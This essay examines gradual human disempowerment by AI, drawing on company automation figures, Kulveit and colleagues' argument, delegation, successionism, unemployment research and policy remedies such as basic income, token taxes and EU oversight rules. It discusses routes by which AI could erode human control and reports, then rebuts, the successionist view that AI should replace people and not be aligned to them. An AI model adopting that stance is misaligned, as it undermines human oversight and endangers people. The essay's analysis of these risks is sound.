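AI companies are automating their own research too, and most of the figures come from the companies themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes the same bottleneck but gives a higher share in its headline. It is hard to infer the speed of research from either share, because if coding were half of a researcher's work, even instant code could only double her speed. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic judged in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

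In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so errors in judging who led a project would distort the estimate. No outsider has repeated the exercise.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and, according to Help Net Security, step in on more than half of the longer tasks that OpenAI's agents complete. That figure leaves out failed tasks, and an intervention could be anything from giving a hint to saving a task that would otherwise have failed.

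Both companies benefit from looking advanced, and neither claims to have removed people from its research. For supporters of augmentation, the speed of Anthropic's change is more worrying than the share of work machines now lead. If the ratings are even roughly right, a quarter of the work went from being led by people to being led by machines in six months, even though Anthropic publicly worries about this shift.

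### Losing influence by degrees

Nobody in these examples set out to take power from people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many such decisions could add up to a permanent loss of human influence, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues start by claiming that economies, cultures and states serve human wants fairly well, though far from perfectly, and that people keep them that way through two kinds of control. Explicit control is deliberate action to steer an institution, such as voting, striking or refusing to buy a product. Implicit control is the influence people have because the institution can't run without them. For example, a café owner needs staff and customers with wages to spend, so she has to offer something to both, whatever she thinks of them. Kulveit's group thinks people overlook implicit control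 because they have never lived without it.

American consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and workers receive about 60 per cent of income. People mostly earn money by making things for one another. If machines do the work, less of the money goes to workers, and firms have less reason to make what workers want. Expectations speed this up. A student who thinks machines will soon translate everything won't train as a translator, which leaves employers with fewer human translators to choose from. In a mild version, people grow richer but lose their influence over what the economy produces. In a severe one, automated firms outbid people for land and energy.

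Culture has depended on people to copy it. An idea that ruined the community holding it tended to disappear too, which set a rough limit on the harm it could do. AI systems can now write stories, recommend them and discuss them, so an idea might spread because machines pass it on easily. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted its remarks, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models, some of which would imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The example is more a curiosity than a warning, because people spread Sydney's remarks after finding them interesting.

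Like Drago and Laine, Kulveit and colleagues expect a government to need its people less once machines generate its revenue and operate its weapons. States also need people to make the law work. Officials use discretion when a rule produces an absurd result, and citizens can usually find out roughly what the rules are. If AI systems drafted and interpreted most legislation, it could become too intricate for anyone to follow without an AI system's help. Citizens would still vote, but neither they nor the politicians they elected would understand the laws.

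Each loss makes the others harder to resist. A company that profits from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, win lighter rules and friendlier customers, and then automate further. Fixing one loss can also worsen another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, it replaces their wages but gains power over people who used to have power over it. If it then regulates what AI systems may write, to protect voters from manipulation, it also gains influence over what voters read.

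The argument is most convincing about bargaining power and least convincing about the economy serving machines. An AI system that runs a factory buys steel and electricity, but it has no use for a factory of its own unless somebody gives it a goal and a budget. The factory's profits belong to shareholders, who are people. Automation would therefore first shift power from workers to owners, as in the critics' second premise. Owners would lose control too only if they let the machines choose the goals as well as do the work, or if they could not tell whether the machines were pursuing the goals the owners had chosen.

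### Handing over private judgement

People also hand over decisions when no competitor is pressing them to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the user might come away with a distorted picture of reality, values not their own, or a plan they would not otherwise have chosen. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people asked about relationships and other personal matters. Some users had Claude write an entire message to a partner or relative and seemed to send it word for word.

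Two of the four authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and others worked at Anthropic, which supplied the data. The researchers saw only conversations, so they could seldom tell what a user went on to do. A person who sends an apology that a model wrote may also mean it. But users rated the riskier conversations more highly than others, and such conversations became more common over the period. A company that trains its models to please users could therefore make the problem worse without intending to, and a rival that made its model more reticent might lose customers.

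### The Silent Consensus

In November 2026 Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, published *The Silent Consensus* on his blog, Hyperdimensional, adapting it from a lecture at Harvard. He asks readers to imagine a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and allocate its capital better than rival companies whose staff use AI. If people only slow this company down, its managers and owners will stop making its decisions. If this happens across the economy, people lose what Ball calls primacy, their collective position as the main actors in the world. As in Kulveit and colleagues' account, this can happen without machines rebelling or owners wanting it.

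Ball thinks many people who work on AI privately expect this. Whether they welcome or dread it, they think it is inevitable or can't picture a convincing alternative. He offers no survey, and he treats their seldom saying it aloud as a sign that they believe it, but they would be just as quiet if they didn't. Some have also rejected it in public, as Alexandr Wang did when he spoke against a "handover". Ball's description of the reasoning is more useful than his claim about how many people share it.

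Ball strongly rejects this outcome, but he also rejects the usual argument against it, that AI is only a tool that recognises patterns and doesn't really understand anything. He thinks people who argue this are denying what the machines can already do, and that a human claim to rule based on being cleverer will fail when people no longer are.

He bases the claim on inheritance and standing instead. People made the civilisation that AI systems learned from, including its laws, songs and arguments about right and wrong, and he thinks each generation holds that past in trust. People also have lives that can go better or worse, and they bear the consequences of their choices. He does not lose his standing as a citizen when his neighbour has better judgement, and he sees no reason why he should lose it when a machine does.

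The argument from standing is the better of the two. It is consistent with Estlund's view that knowing best does not make anyone the boss, and no future improvement in AI can refute it. The argument from inheritance is weaker because machines that have read nearly the whole written record are, as Ball grants, also heirs in some sense. People alive today did not write the laws or the songs either, so having made them can't be what gives a particular person a right to decide.

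Neither argument solves the problem facing the company in his own example. Its owners could fully accept the claims about human standing and still lose their customers if they insisted on making the decisions themselves. Under competition, people can keep a right to decide only if somebody protects those who use it.

### Could people stop in time?

Competition may also work slowly. Suppose two firms start at the same size. One lets machines make its decisions and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other keeps people in charge and grows by 8 per cent. After twenty years, the second firm still has 41 per cent of their combined sales. If the first firm grows by 30 per cent a year, the second is left with about 2 per cent. Whether institutions have decades to respond or only a few years depends on how much human involvement slows growth, and nobody has measured that for a whole economy.

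Progress in AI may not continue at a steady pace either. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two accounts of gradual disempowerment, notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving while it still made serious mistakes, people who catch those mistakes would keep their role in decisions. Progress over the past two years gives little reason to expect a halt soon, but two years of evidence is not enough to support a forecast that spans decades.

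80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* offers another reason for hope, that advanced AI might help people solve the problem. A system that shared its users' goals could warn them that they were losing influence much earlier than any human expert could. Warnings would help people who didn't know about the problem, but they wouldn't remove the pressure to compete. Each fishing crew can know that the fleet is emptying the sea and still go out, because staying in port would only leave more fish for the others. AI could do more by helping the crews negotiate a limit and check that everyone kept to it. It would have to work for all of them, though, and most AI systems will work for a particular company or government that wants to win.

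Owners might also keep control of the goals while machines do the rest. Shareholders already leave nearly every decision to managers whose work they don't understand, but they keep the power to dismiss those managers. 80,000 Hours describes how this could fail. A board overrules its AI system, the share price falls because the system had the better strategy, and the next board is less willing to disagree with its system. After enough of these episodes, directors still have all their legal powers but never use them. The system might also do well on the measures the directors chose, such as profit or engagement, while the directors lose the ability to notice what those measures leave out.

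Still, directors who always accept good advice about how to make money keep control of what the money is for. They could tell the system to keep a factory open at a loss, and an obedient system would do it. But a firm with strong rivals could not afford the loss for long, so competition limits its owners' choice of goals even when the machines are perfectly obedient.

Laws can remove that pressure by binding every competitor at once. In 1833 the British parliament restricted children's work in textile mills and appointed inspectors to enforce the limits. A mill owner who had wanted to send the children home no longer had to fear being undercut by other British mills, and Britain continued to dominate the world textile trade for decades. Regulators around the world still require two pilots in large airliners, although manufacturers have studied flying them with one. This prevents any airline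 from undercutting its rivals by flying with a single pilot.

Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to be stopgaps. The more a rule costs, the more firms gain by evading it, and the easiest way to evade a requirement for human approval is to have a person approve everything. Reviewers in the study by He and colleagues drifted towards doing so without any wish to evade a rule. Countries compete as well, so a government that kept people in charge of its economy or its army might fall behind one that didn't. This is a serious objection to national rules for weapons, where a rival's gain is a direct threat. It is weaker for courts, schools and welfare offices, since no country has to automate its judges because its neighbour has done so. Governments would need international agreements mainly where falling behind could threaten their safety or most of their income.

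### Delegation that people can take back

People constantly delegate without losing control, so the amount that machines do is a poor measure of disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) would count people as permanently disempowered only if they lost both their influence over the future and every realistic way of restoring it. Delegation does not have that result while people keep the right to decide, a replacement for the machine, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The paper also argues that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe does not automatically support the other steps. The figures on code review, for instance, show people doing less of the checking, but the company could still reverse this.

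The company would find it harder to change its mind now than in 2025. To give each reviewer the old workload, it would have to double the number of reviewers or halve the number of changes. If it stopped training reviewers, changing course would become harder still, because the people who understood the code would leave or forget it. The Polish doctors who found fewer growths without AI after their clinics had adopted it may have been losing their skills in a similar way. Delegation can therefore become harder to reverse every year, even though nobody decides to make it permanent.

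One institution may also be unable to reverse a decision that it and its competitors could reverse together. A trading firm can't go back to human traders while its rivals buy and sell in fractions of a second. But American stock exchanges stop all trading for fifteen minutes when prices fall far enough, and did so four times in March 2020. No firm falls behind during the pause, because every firm has to stop. The pause is useful only if somebody can work out in those fifteen minutes what has gone wrong.

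The Netherlands gave a task to machines and then took it back completely. By 2006 most Dutch voters used voting machines. That year campaigners showed on television that they could tamper with the machines, and the government soon withdrew its approval and brought back paper ballots. In 2009 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that voters must be able to check the essential steps of an election without specialist knowledge, which the machines then in use did not allow.

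The Dutch could go back to paper ballots because almost anyone can learn to count them in an evening, and the change only meant more work and a later result. A welfare office that had dismissed its caseworkers ten years earlier would need years to replace them, and people would need their benefits in the meantime. Going back also requires someone who will carry out the order, and a parliament may not be able to disband an automated army that takes orders only from the president it is trying to remove.

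## Is it bad for people to be unneeded?

Suppose the transition goes well. Machines do nearly all the work, everyone has a comfortable income and a vote, and the electorate can still dismiss the government and change what the machines do. The critics' eighth premise implies that people would still be harmed, because nobody would need them. If the premise is false, the case against building such machines rests on the risk that people will lose income and power, which laws might be able to protect.

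### Keynes's permanent problem

The economist John Maynard Keynes raised the question during a slump, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that people in the advanced countries would be four to eight times better off in a hundred years, which takes growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. He thought the needs that people satisfy only by outdoing their neighbours might have no limit, but that people would eventually meet their other needs and turn to other things. Humanity would then face its "permanent problem" of how to use its freedom from economic worry to live well.

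Keynes dreaded the adjustment to a life without the need to work. Evolution had shaped people to struggle for a living, and they might have to discard those habits within a few decades. He expected something like a general "nervous breakdown", and thought it was already visible among the rich. Wealth had taken away the traditional tasks of many prosperous men's wives, who could find nothing enjoyable to replace them. Most people with private incomes but no duties or ties had, in his view, failed disastrously at leisure. He hoped later generations would do better, and suggested sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

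The wives are poor evidence because they may have suffered more from a lack of choice than from a lack of necessity. Many employers in 1930 refused to hire married women.

The fifteen-hour week Keynes predicted never came. Americans still worked almost 39 hours a week on average in 1970. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, interviewed in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), estimates that people now work perhaps 25 per cent less than in Keynes's day. They took most of their gains as extra consumption, much of it to keep up with one another. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* puts more blame on the well-off, who have taken most of the gains in productivity since the 1980s. Neither cause would keep people at work after AGI. Keynes imagined people choosing to work less, but if machines did everything more cheaply, someone who wanted a bigger yacht than his neighbour's couldn't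 earn it by working longer.

### A life of games

Danaher, a legal scholar, fears that algorithms will make government unintelligible, but he is much happier to let machines take people's jobs. *Automation and Utopia* (Danaher, 2019) argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, even if they don't notice, and that societies should hasten its end. He calls the result human obsolescence. Vector's review of the book points out that he means people stop being useful, not that they die out.

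Danaher is more worried about what machines do to the rest of life. They can leave people with nothing to achieve, make the world harder to understand, distract people and manipulate them. They can also turn people into "moral patients", who receive benefits but don't change anything themselves. People could try to stay useful by merging with machines, but he doubts that this would be practical or pleasant. He prefers a "virtual utopia", where people spend their lives on games, with or without computers. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Suits's idea of a game as an activity whose goal and rules people have made up, which covers football and chess and could include writing novels.

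Danaher defended this on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, Mindscape (2020), assuming people had already solved the problem of lost income. He said that besides pay, work offers mastery, a way to contribute, a community and recognition, and that players can get all of these from games, since they improve with practice, give one another pleasure and win admiration. When Carroll wondered whether they would get bored, Danaher replied that people have played chess for centuries without exhausting it. Carroll also suggested that invented rules might feel hollow to someone used to ending the day with a finished chair. Danaher answered that even inventors have to discover how their game works. For example, football's authorities stopped goalkeepers from picking up a teammate's pass only after seeing how dull it made matches. Carroll himself added that fans know somebody made up the rules and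 still care passionately.

Danaher's replies about boredom and rules are fairly convincing, but his reply about contribution is weaker. Giving someone a good game is a kindness, though a smaller one than feeding or curing them. Recognition would also remain scarce, as he admits, because only one player can be the best.

Carroll's most serious question was whether power would be just as concentrated as it is now. Danaher hoped this concentration would matter less, because people who don't have to work to survive can choose what to do. This is a good answer to the worry about bosses, since players can leave a club that treats them badly. But leaving a country is much harder, and people who gave all their attention to games would be moral patients in politics, even if they could vote.

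### When machines can do the hobbies too

Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of redundancy, according to Hammerton's (2024) review of the same title. "Shallow redundancy" is the loss of jobs, and Bostrom's remedy is a culture that teaches people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. Under "deep redundancy", machines could also do better whatever people do for their own benefit. Tiny robots could get a person fit overnight, and brain editing could teach her a language. She could still go jogging or study grammar, but only for enjoyment, because she could get the same benefits without effort.

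In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom compares necessity to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts in shape. He says he isn't trying to sell utopia, and he asks what could replace that support. Pleasure is one answer, and he thinks people dismiss it too quickly. People could also have much richer experiences of beauty and understanding. Like Danaher's players, they could give themselves artificial purposes. A golfer, for example, wants to get the ball into the hole herself with a club, so carrying it there or having a machine do it would defeat the purpose.

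He also thinks some purposes would remain without anyone having to invent them. If Ann wants Ben to do something himself, and Ben cares about what she wants, then he has a reason to do it, and no machine can do it for him. The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, gives the example of a wedding speech. A guest who had AI write an excellent one might still disappoint the couple, who wanted his own thoughts. Similarly, a community that built robots to perform its rituals would not have kept up its traditions.

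This is the best reply to the fear of superfluity, because it describes a way of being needed that doesn't depend on being good at anything. But it works only as long as people still want one another. Greenberg mentions a friend who would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but who wouldn't say that about all her friends. Bostrom doesn't assume this is bad. He suspects that people who grow up with artificial companions may see the objection to them as a hang-up of older generations.

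Hammerton discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's view that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. Bostrom accepts that life in deep utopia would fail this test, but asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate what is good. Hammerton finds this suggestion plausible, but complains that Bostrom neither defends it against rival theories nor explains how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning.

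Bostrom may concede too much to Metz, since being replaceable does not make an achievement worthless. A surgeon who saves a patient has done something valuable even if an equally good surgeon was available. There is a problem, though, when a machine is better than the surgeon. If half as many of the machine's patients die, a surgeon who insists on operating to give his life meaning is putting his patients at greater risk for his own benefit, and a decent person would stop. People could still do things where a worse result hurts nobody, or where somebody wants a human to do them. Bringing up children is harder to classify, since parents want to do it themselves but their children might be better off if the parents had a lot of help.

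Bostrom also hopes that people freed from urgent needs would notice subtler values, such as honouring ancestors or giving a life a beautiful shape. He could be right, but people would have to give up familiar purposes for ones they can barely imagine.

### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Keynes, Danaher and Bostrom all look for something worth doing, but other thinkers hold that people's worth never depended on what they do. Pope Leo XIV made this case in his 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, on "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". He signed it on 15 May, 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, which defended industrial workers' claims to a living wage and their own associations. Those workers could also strike because the factories needed them, whereas people whom no employer needs would have to base their claims on something else.

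Leo bases them on dignity, which he says nobody earns (paragraphs 50 to 53). In Catholic teaching, people have dignity because God created them in his image and loves them, so they can't gain it by being clever or productive, or lose it by being ill or out of work. A 2024 Vatican declaration, *Dignitas Infinita*, distinguishes this dignity from the decent conditions people need to live in. An unemployed man in a filthy hostel lacks those conditions but still has his dignity, which is why it is wrong for him to have to live that way.

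Paragraphs 92 to 96 discuss the "technocratic paradigm", a phrase Pope Francis had used in *Laudato Si'* (2015) for the habit of treating everything outside oneself as material to control, and of letting technology and profit determine what is worth doing. The paradigm is broader than rule by experts, since an elected government with no experts in it can have the same habit. It also bears on superfluity, because a person is superfluous only in relation to some purpose, such as producing steel or collecting taxes. Someone who calls people superfluous without naming the purpose has already started to judge them as equipment.

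The other two passages are about power. In paragraph 107, Leo demands an open debate about the values that a few companies now choose for AI systems. In paragraph 110, he denies that technical power gives anyone a right to govern. For example, being able to build a machine that runs a country's hospitals does not give a company any authority over the patients.

Neither of these demands depends on theology. Estlund reaches much the same conclusion as paragraph 110 without mentioning God, and anyone who believes that people should have a say in the rules they live under can accept paragraph 107. An atheist can also recognise and dislike the technocratic habit, though Francis resisted it partly because he believed that the world is God's creation and people only look after it.

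Unearned dignity is harder to separate from its theology. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) says in its first article that all human beings are born equal in dignity, but doesn't explain why. Immanuel Kant gave a secular explanation, that people can reason about how they ought to act. But newborn babies can't do this, and a future machine might do it very well. Leo's explanation covers every human being regardless of ability. Someone who rejects it can still treat equal worth as a basic commitment, as many people do, but will find it harder to explain why it extends to all humans and only to humans.

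Even with its theology, the doctrine of unearned dignity doesn't show that being unneeded is harmless. A prisoner in solitary confinement keeps his dignity and still suffers terribly. The Church has also long taught that work is good for people, most fully in John Paul II's *Laborem Exercens* (1981). The doctrine explains why a society would owe unneeded people a good life, but it doesn't show whether they could have one without work.

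### Making way for machines

Some people think humanity should hand over the world to AI, even if humans then die out. In *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, the journalist Sigal Samuel describes a gathering of these "successionists". They think AI could become morally superior to people, so it is wrong to hold machines back or even to align them with human values. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, though they did not necessarily agree. The view is at least a decade old. In 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of being a "speciesist", someone who unfairly favours his own species.

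Successionists argue that people should make way for future machines. They start from the reasonable premise that a mind's worth should not depend on whether it is made of flesh or silicon, and add that these machines could have more of whatever makes a mind valuable, such as happiness, understanding or moral insight.

Others who take the idea seriously stop well short of that. Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger writing as a guest of the research organisation Forethought, wants people to hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their values as a result. People would lose control but would not have to disappear. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* argues that successors would be acceptable only if they had traits such as consciousness, individual identity, art and curiosity. Today's systems have nothing like the brain waves that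 seem closely linked to consciousness in humans. A machine might be brilliant without feeling anything, and if people handed the world over to such machines, nobody would be left to enjoy it.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, raises the issue of control in The Trajectory's interview *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. The title is partly true, since nobody planned the industrial revolution or chose how it would end. But people who can't control everything still have good reason not to give up the control they do have.

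Humanists have answered successionism in several ways. On the Vox podcast The Gray Area, Samuel and the host discuss how it borrows religious ideas of salvation and transcendence. This may explain its appeal, but it doesn't show that successionism is false. *A case against successionism for galaxy brain Gavin* tries to justify preferring humanity without relying on bias towards our species. It argues that evolution has made humans into beings that improve themselves. That argument seems risky, because a machine that redesigned itself every month would do better by the same standard.

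A stronger answer is that even if machines are worth more than people, it doesn't follow that people should be removed. A family that would benefit more from a house has no right to evict the people living there. Adding happy machines to the world might be good, but it is a reason to get rid of people only if the two can't coexist, and only for someone who thinks a larger total of happiness can justify killing. Leo's view rules this out, as does almost any theory of individual rights. Successionists could reply that humanity might die out without anyone being killed, through people choosing not to have children. But billions of people would have to agree to this, and there is no sign that they would.

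### Living without work

The argument so far has been about what people would or should value. Research on people without jobs gives some idea of what they actually miss.

The classic study took place in Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people whose textile factory had recently closed. When Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld, Hans Zeisel and their team arrived in late 1931, about three quarters of the 478 families were living on unemployment relief. Villagers had far more time to read and the library had stopped charging, yet they borrowed only about half as many books as in 1929. The researchers also timed people on the main street. The men walked slowly and kept stopping, while the women, who still had households to run, hurried past. Women who had worked in the factory had lost their wages, but their families still needed them at home.

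The team classed 16 of the 100 families it knew best as unbroken, 48 as resigned, 11 as in despair and 25 as apathetic. Monthly income, adjusted for the size of the family, averaged 34 schillings in the unbroken group, 30 among the resigned, 25 among the despairing and 19 among the apathetic. These figures suggest that people needed money as well as work, although the study is famous for showing how much they need work.

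Later research confirms that unemployment makes people unhappy. In 2009 Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined 237 studies that compared people at one point in time and 87 that followed them over time. About 34 per cent of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16 per cent of people with jobs. People's mental health got worse after they lost a job and recovered after they found one, so poor mental health was not simply causing the unemployment. The gap was wider in countries with weak unemployment benefits.

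Shame seems to explain part of the rest. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed unemployed Germans who reached retirement. Their days hardly changed, since they had no job before or after, but they were no longer expected to have one, and they became considerably more satisfied with their lives. Andrew Clark found something similar in Britain, where unemployment hurt people less if many others around them were unemployed too.

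Retirement can help or harm people. Hans Bloemen and colleagues found that when Dutch civil servants were offered early retirement, taking it lowered men's chance of dying within five years by 2.6 percentage points. Andreas Kuhn and colleagues studied Austrian workers in regions where longer unemployment benefits let them stop work sooner. Each year of earlier retirement raised men's risk of premature death by about 7 per cent but had no clear effect on women's. The way people stop working may matter as much as stopping, since the Dutch men chose to leave secure jobs, while many of the Austrians came from declining industries.

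Trials of unconditional cash have found some improvements in wellbeing. In a study by the American group OpenResearch, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others received $50. Those who received the larger payment worked one to two hours a week less than the others and spent most of the extra time on leisure. Their stress and mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement then faded. Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month for two years. They rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for a control group, though fewer than a third of the recipients answered the survey. In a German trial, 122 people who received €1,200 a month for three years became more satisfied with their lives and worked no less than the control group. These trials did not test the effects of being unneeded, because most people in the American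 and German trials still had jobs, and all the recipients knew the money would stop.

An experiment in Bangladesh comes closer to separating the effects of money and work. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees to several weeks of paid work, the same money without work, or neither. Paid work improved their mental wellbeing much more than money alone did, and two thirds of the workers were willing to work another week without pay. The refugees had almost nothing else to do in the camps, so they may have wanted a way to fill the day as much as a chance to be useful.

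A few hours of paid work a week may provide most of the mental health benefit of a job. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues followed more than 70,000 people in Britain and found that going from no job to working up to eight hours a week cut the risk of mental health problems by about 30 per cent. Longer hours brought little further benefit. Some people may have found work because they already felt better, but the result fits Keynes's proposal to share out whatever work remains.

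Evidence from unemployment, retirement and cash grants is a poor guide to a world in which nobody is needed. An unemployed person today usually has less money than her neighbours and feels judged by them. Her friends are at work all day, and her town offers little to do for free. Most of that would change if everyone were out of work but had a good income, so studies of unemployment probably make such a world look worse than it would be. But the evidence could also make it look better than it would be. An unemployed person can hope to find work again, and a pensioner can look back on forty years of it. People on cash grants still depend on nurses and bus drivers, and can imagine doing those jobs. Nobody has observed a large society whose children grow up knowing that no one will ever need their work, so the evidence can't show how they would feel.

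### What money could repair

Someone who loses a job may lose income, status, purpose and control, and money makes up for some of these losses better than others. It fully replaces lost income as long as the payments continue.

Status is a harder problem, because an allowance that feeds people can still humiliate them if it marks them as failures. The evidence from retired Germans suggests that a universal payment would remove much of the shame, since nobody would have to justify receiving it. People would still compete for admiration in games, looks or popularity, and some would lose. But that already happens, and losing is easier to bear when your home doesn't depend on the result.

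Money is much less able to provide purpose. It can pay for a piano, lessons and the time to practise, but it can't make anyone want to listen. The Rohingya experiment suggests that people can have the same income without work and still miss having something to do. Some people would find enough purpose in family, faith, friendship or games, particularly if schools prepared them for it. Others would not, and nobody knows how many. Lacking purpose would be a real harm to them, though it has to be weighed against the harm that dull, exhausting or dangerous jobs do to people now.

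Of the things people lose when they are no longer needed, control is the hardest to make up for with money. A child with generous parents may have everything she wants but make no important decisions. Adults in a fully automated society could end up in the same position without being unhappy about it, so surveys of life satisfaction might never detect the problem. Voting protects them only if it can change things that matter, including how much income they receive and what the machines are used for.

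## Which rules could keep people in charge?

If voters want to decide how much income they receive and what the machines do, they need laws that give them that power, and they need to get those laws passed while politicians still depend on their votes. The critics' ninth premise is that people could not adopt adequate rules in time. The proposals so far would protect people's income, their right to have a person decide their case, their ability to see what AI companies are doing, or their say over how far the technology goes.

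### Income and ownership

A basic income is a regular payment from the government to everyone, whether or not they work. If the United States paid each of its roughly 260 million adults $1,000 a month, the cost would be

260 million × $1,000 × 12 = $3.12 trillion a year.

AI companies take in far less than that. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) and Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) both relied on unnamed sources. If they are right, the two companies together receive about $135 billion a year from customers worldwide. A government that seized all of it, leaving nothing for chips or staff, could pay each American adult $43 a month.

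This comparison makes a basic income look less affordable than it is. A government today would fund it from general taxes, and most people would both pay the tax and receive the money. Americans' personal income is about $26 trillion a year, so a flat 12 per cent tax on it would cover the cost. Someone with an income of $100,000 would pay $12,000 and get $12,000 back, and everyone with less would gain. But most of that tax would come out of wages. If wages collapsed, the government would have to get the money from the owners of the machines, just when those owners had become most powerful.

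Public ownership would give people a claim on the machines in advance. Drago and Laine suggest a sovereign wealth fund that would hold stakes in highly automated companies and be required to pay citizens a set share of its returns. Shares suit the problem because they pay most when profits soar and wages fall, which is when people would most need the income.

A public fund that held shares in AI companies would be expensive to build. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A tenth of the company would then be worth about $540 per American adult, and at a 4 per cent return it would pay each of them about $22 a year. At the same return, a fund would need $78 trillion to pay every adult $1,000 a month. A government could buy shares cheaply only before their value rose, when most voters would not yet see a need for the fund.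 It might do better to ask for shares in exchange for things AI companies want, such as land and power for data centres.

If ministers vote the fund's shares, they control the largest companies as well as the state. Giving every citizen their own shares would avoid this, but people might sell them. Russia gave each citizen a privatisation voucher in 1992, and many quickly sold theirs for very little. A law could forbid people to sell their shares while letting them keep the dividends and the votes.

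Governments could also tax the use of AI. They now raise much of their money from wages, and Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood to show how this source could dry up. If s is labour's share of national income, and ε measures how strongly taxable earnings shrink as tax rates rise, the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of national income, is

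s / (1 + εs).

If ε is 1, lowering the labour share from 60 to 10 per cent reduces this maximum from 37.5 to about 9 per cent.

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on the fragments of text that a model processes. A 10 per cent rate would raise 10 cents on a $1 bill. The customer's own country would collect the tax, so Greece or Argentina could tax the use of American models. Cloud companies would check the token counts from outside. If that failed, the AI company would pay a standard amount for its type of model. Auditors would inspect the model itself only as a last resort. Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody has yet made the first two methods work, and that a company running an open model on its own computers could escape the tax.

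They would exempt AI that businesses buy for their own operations, so as not to discourage investment. But this would exempt a firm that replaces its call centre staff with AI, so the tax would not encourage it to keep them, which is the usual reason for taxing robots. They also prefer to tax tokens rather than computation, because developers keep finding ways to produce the same text with less computing. That is a good argument for a fixed charge per token, but they propose a percentage of the bill, which also falls when developers pass on their savings.

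A government could fix both flaws, but the token tax would raise little soon. A 10 per cent tax would bring in about $4 a month per adult, even if every customer of OpenAI and Anthropic were American and nobody were exempt. If AI revenue grew enough for the tax to fund a basic income, governments would come to depend on money from AI. Irwin and colleagues fear that such governments will neglect their citizens, as some oil states have. They answer that countries should pass the tax early, while governments still have reasons to care about their citizens, but a later government could keep the tax and stop the payments.

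Alaskans have already had this argument. The state has saved part of its oil revenue in a fund since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016, after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut that year's dividend by about half, to $1,022 per resident. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the constitution protects the fund's capital but does not guarantee the dividend. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who had promised much larger payments, but in most years since, the legislature has approved less than the old formula would have paid.

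A payment that a government can withdraw gives people more power in dealing with employers and family, but not with the government. A worker with $1,000 a month can refuse a bad job, and a wife can leave a violent husband, but neither can use the money to stop a legislature from cutting it. Paying everyone automatically helps, because the government then can't quietly punish a critic by rejecting her application. Drago and Laine suggest a constitutional duty to meet people's basic needs, which would also make cuts harder. But somebody has to enforce a constitution, so these schemes can't replace political rights.

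### A person to decide

An income does not give people any say when a computer rejects their loan or ends their job. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

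The word "solely" leaves a gap, since a bank might comply by having a clerk sign whatever the computer recommends. Courts have closed part of this gap. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that Schufa, a German credit agency, was itself making automated decisions if lenders relied heavily on its scores. That year an Amsterdam appeal court also found that humans had played little more than a symbolic part in Uber's decisions to close some drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud.

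Article 14 of the EU AI Act is more demanding because it specifies what the human must be able to do. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit, welfare and policing. Developers must design each system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware that they may trust it too much, overrule its outputs and stop it. When a system identifies people at a distance by their faces, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

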